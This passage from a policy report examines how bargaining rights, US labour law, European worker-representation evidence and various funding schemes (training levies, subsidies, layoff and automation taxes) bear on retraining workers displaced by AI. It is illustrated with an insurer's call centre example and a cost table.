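Employers answer that a firm will invest less if it expects to share the return. The economist Paul Grout set out this hold-up argument formally in 1984. Suppose the system costs 80 to build and saves the firm 100 before it goes out of date a year later. Without a duty, the firm makes 20. With one, it builds the system, then pays the workers 25 to avoid the delay, and so loses 5. A firm that expects this won't build the system. The workers keep their jobs, at least until a competitor automates, but the gain of 20 is lost.

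The damage depends on how much the workers can claim. If the system costs 400 and saves 500 over five years, the firm can pay the 25 and still make 75, so a fixed delay stops only projects with thin margins. A veto with no time limit could let the workers claim half of the 500, and the firm would then lose money because its remaining 250 wouldn't cover the cost.

If the firm and its workers negotiate before the firm has spent anything, they have only the profit of 20 to share in the one-year example. They might take 10 each, and the firm would still build the system. A duty to consult before the decision, as in EU law, therefore creates less hold-up than a right to strike once the system is installed. But the earlier agreement must bind the workers, or the firm faces the same problem later.

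Supporters of the duty add that workers who share in the gains from automation may help increase them. Call staff know which questions a machine will get wrong, but they have little reason to tell a firm that will dismiss them. In the example, their help would have to raise the yearly saving from 100 to 125 to cover the payment of 25. Workers' attitudes can change, as they did among the West Coast longshoremen, who demanded faster mechanization once their pay was secure.

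Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care provider, and an alliance of its unions are trying a version of this. MIT Sloan (2026) describes their national task force on AI, which has five members from each side. They use it to share information about planned systems, discuss concerns and guide training, but it only makes recommendations. The example shows how such cooperation might work, but it isn't evidence that the cooperation is worthwhile.

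### When must an American employer bargain?

The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer with a union to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". On decisions covered by that phrase, the employer must bargain in good faith until the two sides agree or reach a deadlock. After a deadlock, the employer may act alone, and the union may strike. The employer can make other decisions alone but usually has to bargain over their effects, such as severance.

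Unions rely most on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964). In July 1959, four days before its contract with the maintenance workers' union expired, a California manufacturer told the union that an outside firm would take over the work and that negotiating a new contract would be pointless. The company expected to save about $225,000 a year. The Court ruled that it should have bargained first, because the contractor's staff did the same work in the same plant, the company invested no capital, and the savings came from labour costs, which unions and employers often negotiate.

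The Court also upheld an order to restart the maintenance department and take the workers back with back pay. This remedy resembles the last row of the table, but it came more than five years after the dismissals.

Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit it. He argued that decisions to invest in labour-saving machinery "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control" and that employers therefore need not bargain over them. He added that Congress might choose to give unions more say over automation.

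Employers prefer the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). A cleaning company was losing money at a Brooklyn nursing home and gave its roughly 35 workers there three days' notice of dismissal. Their new union asked for a delay to negotiate, and the company refused. The Court held that an employer must bargain over such decisions only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. Closing part of a business for economic reasons did not meet this test.

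Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion used the bargaining example above as an argument against the duty. Mandatory talks, he wrote, "could afford a union a powerful tool for achieving delay". He thought a union would offer the same concessions and ideas in talks over the effects of a decision as in talks over the decision itself. That is doubtful, because an employer that is already free to go ahead has much less reason to accept them. Still, talks over effects can help workers, and the cleaning company eventually agreed severance pay with the union.

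Employers can still break the law by skipping those talks. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law reported a ruling that Forepeak Steel was free to shut down but had to bargain over the effects on its workers. The labour board's usual remedy in such cases is at least two weeks' back pay. For the insurer's 40 workers, that minimum would be $80,000, the same as two weeks of the wages the insurer would save.

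Neither Supreme Court ruling settles the question for AI, and Blackmun expressly took no view on automation in his opinion. Kyriakoudes (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Creative Professions Is the New Subcontracting*, argues that replacing union members with AI is like subcontracting their work, so employers must bargain over it. The comparison fits the insurer well, since it would rent the system by the month, invest little capital and handle the same calls more cheaply.

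The comparison is weaker if AI changes what a firm sells. An insurer that began offering a new kind of advice around the clock could say it had changed the direction of its business. Since 1981, courts have generally asked whether the employer mainly wanted to cut labour costs, and employers can to some extent influence how their motives appear. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that Regal Cinemas should have bargained before dismissing its projectionists. The company attributed the dismissals to technology, but it had installed the automated projectors years earlier.

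### The labour board's direction

The National Labor Relations Board does not appear to have decided a case on layoffs caused by AI, but its general rules determine how easily a union can give up the right to bargain over them in a contract. Many contracts contain a clause that reserves certain decisions for management. In December 2024 the board ruled that such a clause waives the union's right to bargain only if it does so in "clear and unmistakable" terms. The NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard* notes that the board had followed this rule for more than 70 years before dropping it in 2019. Under the 2019 rule, a clause that let management change its "methods of operation" might have let it adopt AI without bargaining.

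The 2019 rule may return. In an August memo, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, the board's general counsel wrote that she would ask the board to restore it (Carey, 2026). She also wants to challenge two 2023 decisions that limited employers' freedom to make changes in line with past practice. The memo does not mention AI, but if the board agrees, a firm that has regularly introduced new software could argue that adding an AI system continues that practice.

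The board traditionally needs three votes to overturn a precedent. In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicts that the board will begin rethinking rules that favour unions. American unions will probably find it harder to use existing law to delay AI, which makes the terms they write into contracts more important.

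Groups that support unions want Congress to act instead. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, written with the union federation's technology institute, backs the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would make it easier to form unions and to strike. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes letting states organise bargaining over AI across many employers at once, which federal law now prevents. If a deal covered the whole industry, the insurer's rivals would have the same costs, so it would lose fewer customers by agreeing to retrain its staff.

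### What happened to pay

If legal rights strengthen workers, their pay or job security should improve. In the best-designed German study, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found that giving workers a third of the seats on supervisory boards left wages unchanged, even where managers had the most freedom to set pay.

This fits the bargaining example. Shareholders can outvote workers who hold a third of the board seats, so a company loses little by disagreeing with them. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must generally give workers half the seats. Kim, Maug and Schneider found in 2018 that skilled workers at these companies were better protected against layoffs when their industry slumped, but earned about 3.3 percent less. They seem to have used their bargaining power to get more job security, partly in exchange for lower wages.

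Works councils have stronger rights over daily working life, and workers at firms with councils earn more. In 2010, Addison, Teixeira and Zwick estimated the difference at about 11 percent, though part of it is probably because councils are more common at firms that would have paid well anyway.

Changes in notice rules provide a closer test, because notice, like a duty to retrain, delays dismissal and costs the firm money. Karen van der Wiel (2010) studied a 1999 Dutch law that changed how much notice many workers could claim, and found that an extra month raised wages by about 3 percent. In Sweden, Cederlöf and colleagues found that workers with a right to longer notice also received larger severance payments, which is consistent with some firms paying workers to leave before their notice ends.

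A retraining duty may lower pay for new recruits. In 1990 Italy made unfair dismissal more expensive for small firms. Leonardi and Pica (2013) found that people who changed jobs around that time started on lower pay, while those who stayed in their jobs took no cut. The fall was largest for young manual workers and in regions with few jobs. Employers thus recovered some of the cost from the workers least able to turn down a low offer.

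There is little evidence on consultation itself. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied Finnish laws that gave workers representatives on company boards and, in 2008, extended shop-floor representation to more firms. They found small effects at most on wages and job security, and concluded that representation mainly helped workers and firms share information. These studies suggest that a right worth a definite amount of money raises pay, while a right to be heard has little effect by itself. None of them concerned automation, where a firm may have much more to lose from a delay.

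### Can one worker bargain with a right to training?

A duty to consult does little for workers with no representatives. American law bars employers from setting up and controlling their own labour organisation, so the insurer could not simply create a works council. An individual right to training avoids this problem.

Suppose each call worker has a right to the twelve weeks of training on full pay in the earlier example, which costs the insurer $17,000 per worker. A worker who has no use for the course but values the $12,000 in wages would give up the right for anything above $12,000, and the insurer would pay anything below $17,000. If they split the difference evenly, she gets $14,500 in cash, when American law would otherwise usually give her nothing.

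Her right entitles her to $14,500 when she leaves but to no share of what the system saves. She cannot delay the system, so she gets the same amount whether it saves the insurer $7,000 or $40,000 a year. She also has to know about the right and be willing to sue alone for a modest sum. Under the Minnesota bill, which sets no payment for failing to train a worker, the insurer could offer her very little.

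Training helps a worker at an insurer more if she can take it long before her job is at risk. A certificate that other employers recognise improves the offers she can get elsewhere, so she has less to lose by turning down a bad offer from the insurer. Employers don't want their workers to have better offers elsewhere, so they will prefer courses on their own software. A right to training therefore strengthens her position only if she chooses the course herself.

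### If AI can replace strikers

A strike works because the firm loses output. In August 1983 about 675,000 American telephone workers struck for three weeks, but most calls still went through because machines already connected them. AI could weaken office strikes in the same way. If it can answer four-fifths of the insurer's calls, a walkout by all 40 call workers interrupts only the remaining fifth. The PRO Act would forbid employers to replace strikers permanently, but a firm could still leave its software running during the strike. Video game performers are an exception because they can suspend consent for their digital replicas, which depend on their own voices and likenesses.

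If a firm can manage without a union's members, the union's threat to strike has little force when talks over retraining reach a deadlock. AI therefore most weakens the rights that rely on strikes, including the American right to bargain.

A court-enforced delay gives workers more leverage when the system would save the firm more money. If the yearly saving rises from 100 to 150, a six-month delay costs the firm 75 instead of 50. If workers bargain for half of that amount, their share rises from 25 to 37.5. But this leverage ends when the firm switches the system on, so workers have to secure any promise of retraining before then.

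## Who should pay for retraining?

Workers who can delay the introduction of an AI system may be able to make their employer pay for retraining. For other workers, lawmakers have to decide whether the employer, all employers together, taxpayers or the companies that sell AI should pay.

One argument for making employers pay is that they chose to automate. The Beijing arbitration panel reasoned this way when it refused to let a company pass the risk of new technology on to its map collector. Employers also gain from automating. The Mississippi Legislature's *Mississippi Human Capital Supplemental Tax Act* (2026), a bill to tax firms that replace people with AI, states that industries that save money this way "should contribute to the re-skilling and retraining of affected workers".

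Workers also make choices that rely on the job lasting. A call worker who has spent ten years learning one insurer's products and software has skills that no other firm will pay for, and she may have turned down other work to stay. Leibenluft adds that losing a job, an income or a standing that someone already had does a particular kind of harm. This argument is stronger the longer someone has worked for the insurer, and it barely applies to someone hired last spring.

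The employer may not keep the saving from automation. If every insurer installs a similar system, competition will push premiums down until policyholders get most of the benefit. It would then be fairer for the public to pay for retraining. President Kennedy made a similar case about trade. He argued that people hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact" and asked taxpayers to help them. But prices take time to fall, and an early adopter keeps the saving until its rivals catch up. A one-off charge equal to a few months' savings would mostly come out of what the firm saves in that period.

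A duty to retrain workers also puts the cost on firms that employed people, while a rival that never hired call center staff pays nothing. Workers could also lose the promised training if their firm fails, as when a translation agency loses its clients to AI and goes bankrupt before its translators finish their courses.

The old employer may be a poor judge of which job a worker should train for next. An insurer, for example, knows its own vacancies but has no reason to find out whether local hospitals need billing clerks. That is a good reason to have someone else choose the course, but the employer could still pay for it.

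### Sharing the cost among employers

Employers fund Sweden's job security councils but do not choose the courses. TUAC's *The Swedish Job Security Councils* puts the charge at about 0.3 percent of payroll, or $180 a year for a worker who earns $60,000. It also notes that the money comes out of what is available for wage rises, so workers bear much of the cost. Soder's *The Swedish Job Security Councils* describes the councils as an exchange between unions, which want security for their members, and employers, which want flexibility.

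Government Executive (2017) describes a woman in Sweden who lost her job at 45. Her council gave her a counsellor and offered to pay for classes in her own field or another if she thought they would help. She soon found work at a turbine manufacturer. OECD's *Back to Work Sweden* attributes the country's relative success with displaced workers mainly to the sharing of responsibility between unions and employers. This arrangement needs organisations that can sign agreements for a whole industry, and few American industries have them.

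The Swedish approach also does not aim to keep people in their old jobs. SNS's *Structural transformation of the Swedish labor market* (2023), a report by economists for a Swedish think tank, recommends helping workers move quickly to new jobs instead of preserving jobs in shrinking firms. It warns that a permanent subsidy for shorter working hours, which Sweden introduced during the pandemic, could slow structural change and reduce productivity growth.

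France requires employers with at least 11 staff to pay a training levy of 1 percent of payroll, or $600 a year on a $60,000 salary. Most workers have a personal training account that grows by €500 a year up to €5,000, and they keep it when they change jobs. The levy deals with the problem Becker described, because a firm that hires away a trained worker has also paid into the system.

But somebody still has to check the courses. French sellers of dubious training pestered account holders so much that parliament banned such pestering in 2022. The account might cover the insurer's $5,000 course, but it is too small to live on, so a worker who had already lost her job would need another income while she took the course.

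### Public money

Germany subsidises training inside the firm through a scheme called *Qualifizierungsgeld*. The federal employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, replaces 60 percent of the net pay that a worker loses while training, or 67 percent if she has children. These rates apply to firms of any size, according to the agency's instructions to its staff, *Fachliche Weisungen Qualifizierungsgeld* (2024). The employer pays for the course and may not pass any of that cost on to the worker, though it may top up her income, according to the agency's *Merkblatt Qualifizierungsgeld*.

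Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and takes home two-thirds of it. In 90 days of full-time training, she would lose about $9,900 in net pay, and the agency would replace about $5,900. Unless her employer made up the difference, she would lose about $4,000, so the worker, the firm and the public would each pay part of the cost.

The scheme covers only workers whose jobs are at risk from structural change and who could have a secure job in the same firm after training, according to Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Qualifizierungsgeld* (2024). At least 20 percent of the staff must need such training, or 10 percent in firms with fewer than 250 employees. The insurer's 40 call workers are under 7 percent of its 600 staff, so they would not qualify on their own. They might qualify for an older subsidy, which pays a quarter of course fees and wages at firms of that size, according to Bundesagentur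 für Arbeit's *Qualifizierungsoffensive* (2024). That would take $4,250 off the insurer's $17,000 bill per worker.

Osmonbekov reports on a smaller proposal by two members of the US House, a Democrat and a Republican. They want a tax credit for 30 percent of a firm's spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year, in subjects such as machine learning and prompt engineering. The credit would mostly help people who keep their jobs, and some of the money would go to firms that would have trained them anyway.

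Other proposals would help workers after they lose their jobs. A 2019 bill would have extended Trade Adjustment Assistance to people displaced by automation. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists proposed going further, with a national training platform and a reserve fund for temporary income support. Manning (2025), in a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends exploring a programme that could grow or shrink with the effects of automation. Congress has not revived the original programme, though a bill to renew it was introduced in March 2026 (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers*, 2026).

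A version of the trade programme for automation would be harder to run. Investigators could compare a factory's sales with import figures, but there are no equivalent records of the tasks that software takes over. OnLabor's *How trade displacement history can prepare for AI displacement now* suggests that states enrol displaced workers automatically, which would avoid the long approvals that held back the trade programme. But if enrolment depended on employers' layoff notices, no one in New York would have been enrolled, because no employer there had ticked the box for automation.

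The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes special aid for workers displaced by AI: "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." It argues that governments should strengthen unemployment insurance for everyone because nobody yet knows which workers AI will displace. President Nixon made much the same proposal in 1973, when he tried to phase out the trade programme in return for more generous benefits for all. Leibenluft sees general insurance as a minimum and expects some workers to need more.

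Senator Wyden's bill takes the general approach of setting national minimum standards for benefits. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the 52 weeks of benefits would begin when unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Senator Kelly's bill would replace at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call, or at least $22,500 for someone earning $60,000 a year. That is more than 90 days' pay plus a course, and the worker could spend those weeks training or looking for work.

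Wage insurance would help a displaced worker once she took a lower-paid job. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes a federal version for older workers whose pay falls because of AI. Limiting it to AI would require somebody to prove that AI caused the fall in pay, which is much harder than checking that pay fell.

### Taxing layoffs or automation

Blanchard and Tirole (2008), in *The Joint Design of Unemployment Insurance and Employment Protection*, argue that the state should pay unemployment benefits and recover the money through a tax on layoffs. In their simplest model, the best tax for each dismissed worker equals the benefits that worker receives.

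A one-year example shows why. Suppose a worker earns $60,000, and if she lost her job, her time would be worth $20,000 to her in odd jobs or unpaid work. A $40,000 benefit would leave her no worse off. Replacing her with a $30,000 machine would save the firm $30,000, but society would lose $10,000 because it would spend $30,000 to free time worth $20,000. With a $40,000 layoff tax, replacing her would cost the firm $70,000, so it would keep her. If the machine cost only $18,000, replacing her would cost $58,000, so the firm would go ahead and society would gain $2,000.

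Unemployment benefits have to fall short of full insurance so that people keep looking for work. Blanchard and Tirole find that the layoff tax should then be higher than the benefit, because layoffs hurt poorly insured workers more. They also advised France to adopt a layoff tax, cut payroll taxes and reduce the role of the courts in dismissals, so that employers would pay a known amount instead of facing a lawsuit. American states already have a weak version of this tax, in which firms whose former staff claim more benefits pay a higher unemployment tax, up to a limit.

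A layoff tax applies whatever the cause, so nobody has to determine whether AI was responsible. Recent state bills have targeted automation instead. The Mississippi bill would have charged employers with at least 50 staff a yearly tax of $5,000 for each of the first ten positions that AI eliminated, $7,500 for each of the next 40 and $10,000 for each one after that. Rates would have started at half these amounts and reached their full level in the third year. The insurer's 40 positions would eventually have cost it $275,000 a year, and the bill set no end date for the tax.

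A Mississippi bill would have let employers deduct from its proposed tax the full cost of retraining a worker for another job in the company, up to $7,500, but only 75 percent of the cost of an outside programme, up to $5,000. A $5,000 course would therefore have earned a credit of $5,000 inside the firm and $3,750 outside it, which would have favoured in-house courses even for workers who would do better elsewhere. The bill also prevented a common way of avoiding the tax by taxing positions that a firm left unfilled, at half the rate for two years. It died in February 2026, less than a month after its introduction, according to BillTrack50's *Mississippi Human Capital Supplemental Tax Act* (2026).

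The New York State Senate's *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025) would base the charge on profits. A firm that displaced enough workers would pay 2 percent of its business income toward retraining or the unemployment fund. The threshold for a firm with 600 staff is 100 workers, so the insurer would owe nothing for displacing 40. A firm of that size with $50 million in business income would owe nothing for displacing 99 people and $1 million for displacing 100.

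Its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, later dropped the tax and pursued the reporting bill that now awaits the governor's decision. In the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), she says people kept asking, "if you raise that tax, where does the money actually go?" The tax proposal listed possible uses for the money but left the labour commissioner to divide it. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who worked with her on the revision, objected to the tax itself, saying companies should not pay a penalty for adopting technology that makes them more productive.

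The New York State Assembly's *robot tax act* (2025) would charge a firm a one-time tax equal to the state and local taxes on the displaced worker's last year of wages. The money would replace a year of lost public revenue, but the bill sets none aside for the worker. Neither New York's displacement taxes nor Mississippi's became law.

A tax on AI itself would not require counting displaced workers. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the U.S. House bill on tokens described earlier, would take 2 percent of the value of tokens or 3 percent of AI revenue, whichever raises more, and the rates would rise with unemployment. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a 3 percent tax on model revenue, though he said it was against his economic interest.

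### The cost of replacing one worker

Suppose the insurer also employs an underwriting assistant who earns $60,000 a year, and AI can do her job for 30 percent of that, or $18,000, saving $42,000 a year. Using the $5,000 course from the earlier example, the table shows what the employer would pay under several schemes and how long the saving would take to cover that amount.

| Scheme | Employer's cost | Time for the saving to cover it |
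|---|---|---|
| Token tax of 3 percent, if the supplier passes it on | $540 a year | 5 days each year |
| India's fund, 15 days' wages | $2,500 | 3 weeks |
| New York's robot tax | Roughly $3,000 | Almost 4 weeks |
| Germany's subsidy, with no top-up | $5,000 | 6 weeks |
| 90 days' pay | $14,800 | Just over 4 months |
| 90 days' pay and a course | $19,800 | Under 6 months |
| Mississippi's tax over five years, for one of the first ten positions | $21,250 | 6 months |

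The 90-day figures assume that the system is already running and the assistant has nothing to do. If she keeps working and the insurer switches the system on when she leaves, the insurer pays her $14,800 but saves $4,400 in AI costs, so the delay costs $10,400. If the insurer gives notice during testing instead, it pays only for the course and any working hours she spends on the course.

These sums are small beside a saving of $42,000 a year, though they would weigh more on a system that saved little.

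### Matching the payer to the aim

Slowing automation would require a much larger charge than any in the table. The tax in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, 35 percent of the wage, would cost the insurer $21,000 a year for this job, almost 40 times as much as the token tax.

Who should pay for training depends on whether the worker can stay at her firm. If the firm has another job for her, it has good reason to train her well for it, and a subsidy like Germany's can help a firm that has to retrain many people at once. If she has to leave, an industry fund or a public programme can pay for a course that suits her next employer, even if her old firm closes.

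Income support works best when it doesn't depend on why a worker lost their job. Unemployment benefits can start right away, and wage insurance can start as soon as the worker takes a lower-paying job. A layoff tax could make employers cover part of the cost.

Taxes on displaced positions are a poor source of revenue because employers decide what to report. If firms had owed Mississippi's lowest full rate, $5,000 a year per job, on all 142,393 job cuts that they attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, they would have paid about $712 million. At the trade programme's typical $7,500 a year, that would have paid for a year's training for about 95,000 people, with nothing left for their living costs. But many employers would have given another reason for the cuts to avoid the tax. A tax on AI sales would be harder to avoid because suppliers have to bill their customers anyway.
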